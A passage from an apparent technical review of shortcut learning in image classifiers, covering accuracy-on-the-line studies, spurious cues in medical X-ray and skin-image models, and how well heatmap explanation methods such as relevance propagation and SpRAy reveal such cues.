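The conclusion depends partly on how one measures the drop. OpenAI's small model misclassified 30.9% of the easy photographs and 54.4% of the hard ones, about 1.8 times the rate. The larger model made far fewer errors in both groups, but changing the background roughly doubled its error rate, from 14.6% to 29.7%. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold under a measure that allows for differences in overall accuracy.

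Different models tend to rely on spurious cues for the same labels, so changing models may not change which labels are affected. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much the accuracy of 89 models on each label depended on spurious cues. Across labels, this dependence had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

### Accuracy on the line

The strongest evidence that better models help in new conditions comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared accuracy on an internal test with accuracy on an external one. When they plotted one against the other, the models lay close to a straight line in most comparisons. External accuracy was usually lower, but the models that did best internally also did best externally.

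The line is clearest on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $A$ with $\Phi^{-1}(A)$, the inverse of the normal curve used in the theory section. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If the values in a new place are 0.7 times the internal ones, a model with 97.7% internal accuracy scores 91.9% there, and one with 84.1% scores 75.8%. Both do worse, but their order stays the same.

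$R^2$ measures the fit and equals 1 when every model lies exactly on the line. $R^2$ was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on a new test set that other researchers had collected by closely following the original procedure. On photographs from unfamiliar camera traps, it was 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch. On tissue slides from a new hospital, there was no clear line, and models with 95% internal accuracy scored from about 50% to 95%.

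Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that helps explain both the pattern and its exceptions. Each class of images is normally distributed around a centre, $\mu$ for one label and $-\mu$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier has weights $\theta$. In the new place, $\mu$ becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a direction of length 1, and $\sigma$ becomes $\gamma\sigma$. The two accuracies then satisfy

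$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term on the right is the straight line. The second depends on how closely the change in the images aligns with what the classifier uses. If $\Delta$ is a random direction among many thousands, this term is almost always close to zero, and every classifier falls near the line. But if wolves stop appearing on snow, the change is along a direction some classifiers rely on heavily. For those classifiers the second term is large and negative, so they can fall far below the line even if their internal accuracy is excellent.

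### When the line hides a shortcut

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which models with higher internal accuracy had lower external accuracy. In such cases, a developer who picks a model by its internal score will miss the best one for the new conditions. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the usual relationship.

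A more basic objection is that many external tests barely change the relation between the spurious cues and the labels. In the two-feature model from the theory section, the rule that relies mostly on the background is more accurate than the object-only rule until about 16% of the photographs have a reversed background. In a new place where 10% do, its accuracy would still be higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.1%. Accuracy in the two places would rise together, and anyone using the external test to choose between the rules would pick the one with the shortcut.

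Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived the conditions under which an external test reveals reliance on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They found that most of the leading test collections still show accuracy on the line, which suggests that they are poor tests for shortcuts. They recommend looking for events that disrupt the usual correlations, such as a pandemic. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment.

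*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that tests designed specifically for spurious correlations give conflicting results about which training methods work best, and that some of these tests are not valid for comparing methods.

Averaging over all the pictures in a single external test can also hide a shortcut. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reused the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues. They trained 2,980 models on pictures from three locations and tested them on 6,122 pictures from a fourth. Across all the test pictures, internal and external accuracy had a correlation of 0.89. The researchers then used a program to search for the test pictures on which this correlation was lowest. It found about 1,000 pictures with a correlation of −0.77,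 meaning that models that did better at the known locations tended to do worse on these pictures.

A search through thousands of pictures could easily find a pattern that exists only by chance, so the researchers used some models for the search and others to measure the final correlation. The correlation stayed strongly positive on randomly chosen pictures and was near zero on the pictures that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty doesn't explain the negative correlation. Incorrect labels could produce one, because a better model would more often give the true answer and be marked wrong. But the correlation was clearly negative on as many as 1,500 pictures, about a quarter of the test set, and experts are unlikely to have mislabelled so many.

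The size of the problem varied widely between collections. In one that tests models on sketches, the correlation was clearly negative for only about 6% of the pictures. In the preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that averaging over different kinds of picture "often" produces the usual positive correlation, but in the final version's abstract they write only that it "can".

The researchers found these pictures without identifying the cue. Many of the selected bobcats were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the bobcats left out were more often centred and in daylight. Daylight may therefore be one of the cues, but the researchers could not establish this from the photographs alone. They also used language and vision-language models to describe what set the selected pictures apart. The answers included frost, motion blur and glare, but the method gave inconsistent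 results.

Vision-language models not trained specifically on these tasks showed no such reversal. Their correlation on the selected camera-trap pictures was 0.84. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness. The locations may all have been new to the models, or all familiar if the public dataset was in their training data.

We can therefore reasonably expect a model with higher internal accuracy to perform better on average in a new place, but it can still do worse on a substantial minority of pictures. Developers can't yet rely on software to warn them when this will happen. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that predict a model's accuracy on new images without labels, and these methods failed on datasets whose groups had strong spurious correlations. A developer who expects such correlations to change still needs labelled photographs from the new place,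 with enough from each group to measure the model's accuracy on that group separately.

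## Medical images: tests across hospitals and patient groups

In medicine, a vision system's new setting is usually another hospital. Hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and labeling methods, so a network trained at one can learn cues that are uninformative at another.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai Hospital 42,396 and a network run by Indiana University 3,807. The researchers trained the same type of convolutional network on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both together. They held back a fifth of the patients at those two hospitals for internal tests and used the Indiana X-rays only for external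 tests. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The 0.931 in the last row needs explaining, because the same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, about as well as at the hospitals that supplied its training data. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815, which people usually cite, therefore only looks like a good network failing at an unfamiliar hospital.

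The other measures show the same pattern. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test set so that the network caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. At that threshold, it correctly cleared 70.6% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the combined test set, but only 23.0% in Indiana and 23.4% at NIH.

### Ranking patients by hospital alone

The combined score is high because pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

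The counts for the full collection show where this number comes from.

| | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 |
| Total | 15,868 | 138,648 |

AUROC compares random pairs, each made up of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 79.9% of those without. A random pair therefore falls into one of three cases:

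- The X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, with probability 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731. The rule ranks this pair correctly.
- Both are from the same hospital, with probability 0.252. The rule gives them equal scores, which counts as half.
- The X-ray with pneumonia is from NIH and the other is from Mount Sinai, with probability 0.017. The rule ranks this pair wrongly.

The result is

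$$\text{AUROC} = 0.731 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.252 = 0.857 .$$

The small difference from 0.861 arises because the test set contains only a fifth of the patients, in slightly different proportions.

The same breakdown explains the network's 0.931. In about a quarter of the pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and on those the network scored 0.805 or 0.733, depending on the hospital. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have ranked about 98% of the mixed pairs correctly. That ability doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai, who needs to know which Mount Sinai patients have pneumonia.

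Adding the Indiana X-rays to the combined test set raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.934, so a developer who pooled the X-rays from all three hospitals into one test would have seen no sign of a problem.

### Can a network tell which hospital an X-ray came from?

To use this rule, a network must be able to identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network that correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images and 95.6% of the Indiana ones.

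The metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right was one strong clue to the hospital. But when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have hidden the hospital. The researchers suspect the cause is subtle differences in how each hospital takes, processes and compresses its images.

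Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error on 6,254 portable X-rays. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers later looked through the images themselves and only then found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department stored its images with black and white reversed.

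### Changing only the pneumonia rate

A network that can identify the hospital may not use that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every sample, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but they varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. For each sample, they trained a network on some of the patients and tested it on held-out patients from the same sample and on the Indiana X-rays.

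The third column below applies the ranking calculation to each sample.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC from hospital alone | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

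When the rates were equal, the network did about equally well on both tests. As the rates moved apart in either direction, its internal score rose and its Indiana score fell. This pattern is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop, because the hospitals, scanners and labelling methods were the same in every sample.

The fall in the Indiana score is less certain than the rise in the internal score. The Indiana collection contains only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and 0.552 to 0.730 for the network in the last row.

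### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

Disease rates differ most between sources when one supplies all the sick patients and another supplies all the healthy ones. Ranking patients by source alone then gives an AUROC of 1. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers published several X-ray classifiers trained on such data.

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington rebuilt such a training set and tested networks on images from the same set and from other hospitals. Performance fell by half on the external images, according to their department, the Allen School (2021). The researchers then used heatmaps and AI-generated image changes to look for the cues the networks used. Besides the lungs, the networks responded to text markers, the corners of the image and the patient's position. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays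 are not suitable* adds that the team trained and audited hundreds of slightly different models, so the result does not depend on a single training run.

They also trained networks on a second collection from a single region, which they had expected to contain fewer misleading differences. Those networks lost a similar amount of performance on external images.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, compared networks trained on two datasets of similar size. One dataset was COVIDx, a public collection. The other came from Henry Ford Health, a hospital system in Michigan, and included patients with and without COVID-19 from the same hospitals and months. The researchers tested both networks on three outside collections.

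| Training set | Internal test | Wisconsin | Spain | Multiple institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A developer who compared internal AUROCs would have chosen the COVIDx network, which was only slightly better than chance everywhere else.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a possible cause with networks they call shortcut detectives. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays from another hospital, changed the sharpness or contrast of a randomly chosen half, and trained networks to tell the altered X-rays from the others. None of the training images were labelled for COVID-19. The sharpness detective still separated COVIDx's positive and negative images with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast detective scored 0.81. On the three outside collections, the detectives scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

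The result shows that sharpness and contrast differed between COVIDx's two classes, but the COVIDx network may not have relied on those differences, since the collection may contain other cues that are just as easy to learn.

### What a lower score at a new hospital proves

An external test can refute the claim that a system will do as well elsewhere as it did on its original test data. The COVIDx network's AUROC of 0.60 in Wisconsin refutes that claim for this network. The drop alone does not prove that the network used a shortcut, because AUROC also depends on which patients a hospital treats and how it labels them.

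Suppose a network measures only real signs of disease. Its scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 for healthy patients, 1 for mild cases and 2 for severe cases. If the means for healthy and diseased patients differ by $d$, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal probability used in the theory section. The AUROC would be 0.92 at a hospital where every case is severe and 0.76 at one where every case is mild. The same network can therefore have different AUROCs at two hospitals without using a shortcut.

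Wrong labels can have a similar effect. If a fifth of the patients labelled "severe" at a second hospital are actually healthy, the network can do no better than chance on them, and its measured AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.84.

Both explanations are possible in the pneumonia study. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Patients' average age was 63 at Mount Sinai, 50 in Indiana and 47 at NIH. At Mount Sinai, software labelled an X-ray positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. In Indiana, people read the reports and assigned the labels. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate all these influences. They also point out that an external score can be higher than the internal score, for example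 when the new hospital has cleaner labels and clearer cases.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) recommends working out how the images and labels came about before choosing how to collect data or train a model. A drop in performance caused by a different scanner needs a different remedy from one caused by patients with milder disease or a looser definition of pneumonia.

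### Chest drains

Chest drains may be a cue that works the same way at every hospital, so testing a model on images from another hospital would not reveal that it relies on them. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. A drain on an X-ray therefore usually means that doctors have already found and treated the patient's pneumothorax.

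*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test set for drains and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

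| Test images | AUROC for pneumothorax |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The network did worst on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who most needed it to work, since the condition can kill but is usually harmless once treated. Zech and colleagues describe how such a network might fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive before receiving a drain.

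The gap is only a rough measure of reliance on drains. If the researchers had compared both kinds of pneumothorax with the same set of other X-rays, the overall AUROC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91 rather than 0.87, so the comparison sets probably differed. Cases without drains may also be harder to see or have less reliable labels. In the same study, a hip fracture network detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, with no spurious cue involved.

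Clustering can sometimes find such a group without a radiologist spotting it first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a standard clustering program to sort the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features. In one cluster with many errors, 17% of the X-rays showed drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. The same method failed to separate the important groups in a collection of bone X-rays.

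*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap in MedCLIP, a vision-language model for medical images. The study left the model's image network unchanged and trained simple classifiers on its output, using the NIH X-rays. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

This doesn't necessarily mean that MedCLIP relies less on drains. Pedersen and colleagues appear to have split the X-rays without pneumothorax by drain as well, which changes what the gap measures. For example, if 10% of the X-rays without pneumothorax showed a drain, a detector that responds only to drains would score 0.95 on pneumothoraces with drains and 0.45 on those without, when both groups are compared with all the X-rays without pneumothorax. If X-rays with drains were compared only with each other,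 and those without drains only with each other, the detector would score 0.5 in both groups, so the gap would be zero even though the detector used only drains.

The drain labels were also unreliable. People had labelled drains in the pneumothorax cases, but a program had labelled the other X-rays, and it marked about 46% of those in the test set as having a drain. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images and found drains in three that were marked "no drain". Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but enough to cast doubt on a comparison that depends on these labels. They also found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases in another public collection.

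### Ink around moles

Surgical ink, like a drain, can reveal a doctor's earlier judgment. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it, so a network could learn to associate the ink with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

Winkler, Fink and Toberer (2019), in *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested how surgical ink markings affected a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used close-up images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly increased the number of harmless moles it labelled as melanoma. Heatmaps linked these false alarms to the blue markings.

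This error is a false alarm, which may lead to an unnecessary operation, whereas a missed pneumothorax may leave a patient untreated. The study included only 23 melanomas, so it gives better evidence about false alarms than about missed cancers.

### Hiding the lungs

Most of these studies tested for a cue that researchers already suspected. Another approach is to hide the part of the image a doctor would need and see whether the network can still make the diagnosis.

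In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained networks to detect five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lungs). One set of networks received complete X-rays. For the others, they blacked out either the lungs or everything except the lungs, using the lungs' outline or a rectangle.

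When a rectangle hid the lungs and much of the rest of the chest, the lowest AUROC among the five conditions was 0.74, for pneumonia. Predicting each condition from only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray gave AUROCs of 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.70 to 0.77 for the other four. The visible part of the image must therefore contain information beyond these three variables.

Some of that information could be medically relevant. When the mask follows the lungs' outline, part of the heart stays visible, which helps in diagnosing an enlarged heart, and fluid can collect just outside the outline. As a check, a radiology resident with five years of experience read some of the masked X-rays. The resident found two of the 35 instances of disease in images without lungs, one of them an enlarged heart. This suggests that the networks were using something other than ordinary medical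 signs, though a single reader may have missed signs that were there.

Networks trained on complete X-rays also did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs, for all five conditions. Cutting tightly around the lungs removes useful tissue at their edges and produces an image unlike any in the training set, so the result doesn't show that the networks ignored the lungs. Scores recovered as the researchers widened the visible area.

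On complete NIH X-rays, the networks trained on complete PadChest X-rays scored 0.56 to 0.72, and those trained on PadChest X-rays without lungs scored 0.51 to 0.63. The second result fits the idea that the hidden cues were specific to PadChest. However, those networks were tested on images that both came from a new hospital and showed the lungs.

In a second task, the researchers trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose largely from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. With the disc hidden, the networks had an AUROC of 0.58 or 0.44, close to chance. With only the disc visible, they reached 0.78, which suggested that they weren't using a shortcut. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images alone, the AUROC rose to 1.0. Disc size is not by itself a sign of glaucoma, so a network can use the relevant part of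 the image and still rely on a shortcut.

### Predicting beer from a knee

If an image contains traces of the hospital and the patient, a network should be able to predict things medically unrelated to the body part shown. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained small convolutional networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer. The AUROC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

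The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project with several clinical sites. ZME Science reports that networks also predicted the clinical site (98.2%) and the patient's sex (98.7%) and race (92.1%). The article calls these figures accuracies, but it also mislabels the AUROCs for beer and beans as accuracies, so these may be AUROCs too. If beer drinking varies by region, sex or race, a network can use signs of those to predict it without detecting any effect of beer on the knee.

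Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that when researchers prevented a network from learning one cue, it learned another instead. It also reports that a network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

The predictions were right more often than chance, but it would be a mistake to treat them as a medical discovery. Nobody believes that beans leave a mark on the knee, but a researcher who saw an AUROC of 0.73 for a more plausible condition might conclude that the condition is visible on an X-ray. Hill and colleagues therefore ask for stronger evidence before anyone claims that a network has found a new medical sign in an image.

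### Differences between identical machines

Using the same equipment everywhere may not solve the problem, because machines of the same model can leave different traces in their images. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, in which a device sends pulses of light into the body and records the sound waves that tissue produces as it absorbs them. Doctors can use it to map blood oxygen, for example.

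The researchers compared four devices of the same commercial model and found differences in sensor noise, laser energy and broken sensors. After they corrected the patient images for the known faults, networks could still identify which device had produced an image, with an AUROC of 1.0. On patches of three by three millimetres, about 1% of the image, the AUROC was 0.98 with data from many wavelengths of light and 0.74 with data from only one.

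Next, they trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, which reduces blood flow to the limbs, while varying the correlation between the disease and the device that produced the image. They measured this correlation with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when there is no link and 1 or −1 when the device determines the diagnosis. If half the patients are sick and half the images come from each device, a value of −0.5 means that 75% of the patients on one device are sick, compared with 25% on the other.

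A network trained with a link of −0.5 between device and disease did well only on test sets with a link at least as strong in the same direction. Its AUROC fell steadily as the link in the test set weakened and then changed direction. A network trained without a link did about equally well on every test set. When the link was at its maximum, networks predicted disease for every patient on one device and for none on the other.

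The researchers created these links themselves, but a similar link could easily arise if a hospital scanned its patients on one device and healthy volunteers on another. Dietterich's advice to photograph insects in random order would help here too.

### Age, sex and race as cues

Cues can also come from the patient, such as sex in Müller and Berens's chest X-ray experiment. DeGrave gives age as another example. If COVID-19 is more common in older patients, a network may give a patient a higher COVID-19 score for looking old. The association is real, but a doctor would assume the score came from signs of disease in the lungs.

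Finding information about a patient's race or sex in a network's internal features doesn't show that the network uses it for the diagnosis. Worse performance for one group doesn't show this either, since the groups may differ in how severe their disease is or how well doctors have labelled it.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* tests whether networks whose internal features contain more information about race also have larger differences in error rates between Black and White patients. The researchers trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and, as a second task, to predict whether the patient was Black or White. They increased or decreased the amount of information about race in the features by changing how much the second task influenced training, in either direction.

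They did, with a correlation of 0.469 across 25 settings, each with five training runs. The researchers conclude that the networks were using race as a shortcut. Some of the other networks were fairer than the original and detected enlarged hearts about as well, so in this case reducing the reliance on race did not require giving up accuracy.

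## Explanation tools: what they reveal and what they miss

Explanation tools are meant to show developers what a classifier relies on before anyone has thought to test for it. In their best-known success, these tools showed that a horse classifier relied on a copyright tag.

### A copyright tag on horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers long used to compare classifiers on 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network first trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises many small patches of a picture as a list of numbers and applies a linear rule to them. The two were almost equally good on horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier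 ranks pictures with a horse above those without, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while some of the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted a small copyright tag in the lower left corner of the picture. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs, in both the training and test sets. The tagged pictures came from one online collection of horse photographs, and nobody had noticed the problem while the dataset was a standard test.

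To check whether the tag affected the answer, the researchers edited it out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These are individual examples, but the classifier also recognised a considerably larger share of horses in tagged test photographs than in untagged ones.

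The researchers call this behaviour a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by watching its trainer's reactions. The name is now commonly used for classifiers that get the right answer from a spurious correlate.

The study suggests two reasons why only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. The Fisher vector method describes several areas of each picture separately, such as its quarters, which makes it easy to learn that a pattern belongs in one corner. The neural network had already learned about zebras and other horses from the larger and more varied ImageNet collection. It would be wrong to cite reliance on the tag as a neural network's mistake, although the study found that the network used a different spurious cue.

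### How relevance propagation produces a heatmap

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. A network computes its score layer by layer, from the pixels to the output, and this method works backwards from the score. It divides the score among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed, then divides each unit's share in the same way, until it reaches the pixels. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the share of the score that unit $j$ received, then unit $i$ receives

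$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\,R_j .$$

The shares in each layer add up to the original score. In an invented example, a network gives "horse" a score of 6, with 4 from unit A and 2 from unit B. The tag supplied three quarters of A's input and one quarter of B's, and the horse supplied the rest. The tag therefore receives 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5, and the horse receives 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5. The heatmap would be brighter at the tag.

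Researchers use variants of this rule for different layers and types of classifier. For the Fisher vector classifier, they spread each feature's share evenly over the patch it came from, so its heatmaps are coarser than the network's.

Relevance propagation requires access to a classifier's internal calculations, while LIME needs only the classifier's outputs. Relevance propagation estimates how much each pixel contributed to the score. Gradient-based methods instead mark the pixels where a small change would alter the score most, and a pixel can contribute a lot even if changing it slightly would make little difference.

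### A cue that people missed in the heatmaps

Someone still has to look at the heatmaps, and a large dataset produces thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed a method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect a few from each group:

1. A program computes a heatmap for every picture with a given label.
2. It shrinks each heatmap to a small grid, such as 20 by 20 squares.
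3. It links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
4. It uses these links to estimate how many separate groups there are and which heatmaps belong to each.

The fourth step uses a result from graph theory. Let $W$ be a table with a 1 for each linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and let $D$ be a diagonal table listing each heatmap's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of $D - W$ equals the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the program looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump.

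The program found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps. Heatmaps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted the hurdles at riding competitions. The other two groups highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The network's horse heatmaps formed a single group.

SpRAy separated out a small group of aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted smooth blue bands at the edges of the picture. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the gaps above and below wide photographs by repeating the edge pixels. This produced the blue bands when the photograph showed an aeroplane in the sky. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing this pattern.

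They then tested the cue by filling the gaps in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score of the aeroplane photographs. Random noise lowered it most, and plain sky blue had a much smaller effect. In photographs without an aeroplane, plain bands of a suitable colour tended to raise the score. The bands influenced the network's output, but the network did not depend mainly on them to recognise aeroplanes.

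Both the tag and the bands were always in about the same place, which suits SpRAy because it compares heatmaps square by square. A hummingbird feeder can be anywhere in a photograph, so SpRAy would probably be worse at grouping the heatmaps that highlight it.

### Testing heatmaps on a planted cue

Successful examples show that an explanation tool can work, but not how often it fails. To measure the failure rate, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues deliberately trained faulty classifiers and checked whether heatmaps revealed the faults (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020).

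To create one fault, researchers pasted birds onto pictures of sky and dogs onto pictures of bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures gave 97% of the backgrounds the matching "bird" or "dog" label even with no animal present, so the researchers knew it had learned the background cue. They then compared the network's heatmaps from 15 explanation methods with a reference heatmap that contained only the background. Similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means that two heatmaps look identical.

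That reference accounted for how each method responds to the background alone. With a stricter reference that marked the whole background, similarity was 0.44 to 0.70 for most methods and below 0.1 for two. The researchers conclude that the methods reveal the background cue, but that it would not always be obvious to someone looking at a single heatmap.

To test another fault, researchers gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label. They compared heatmaps for the same picture from a network trained with its correct label and one trained with its wrong label. The heatmaps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, so a developer would have trouble using them to find mislabelled pictures.

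Several methods, including some variants of relevance propagation, also failed a more basic test. When researchers replaced the weights in a trained network's upper layers with random numbers, destroying what those layers had learned, the methods still produced much the same heatmaps. Such heatmaps can't explain a decision that depends on the upper layers. This is a good reason to check a heatmap by editing the picture, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag.

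In one study, 54 people played the role of quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier.

| Classifier | Median rating with each of the three heatmap methods |
|---|---|
| No fault | 4, 4, 3 |
| Relied on a planted background | 2, 2, 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1, 2, 1 |

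Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the background classifier highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended it. They rejected the classifier with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because its predictions were wrong. A classifier that relies on a shortcut makes few mistakes on ordinary pictures, so users usually wouldn't have this warning sign.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

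Someone testing for a known cue can choose pictures that contain it, but a developer who doesn't suspect a cue may look only at pictures without it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three cues in the training pictures for a single label: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

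They first measured whether each classifier relied on the cue, without using any explanation tool. They chose pictures that lacked the cue and that the classifier had not given the label paired with the cue in training, then added the cue. The spurious score is the share of these pictures that the classifier then gives that label. If adding a hospital tag to 100 such X-rays switches 90 of them to the label, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a classifier faulty if its score was above 0.85 and normal if its scores for all three cues were below 0.1.

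They then tested three kinds of explanation. Besides heatmaps, these were concept activation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined, and a method that lists the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction. They examined each in three situations:

- For a faulty classifier and a picture with the cue, does the explanation point to the cue?
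- For pictures without the cue, do a faulty and a normal classifier produce different explanations? If they don't, a developer who looks only at such pictures has no reason to suspect anything.
- For a picture with the cue, does a normal classifier's explanation look like a faulty one's? If so, the tool can raise a false alarm.

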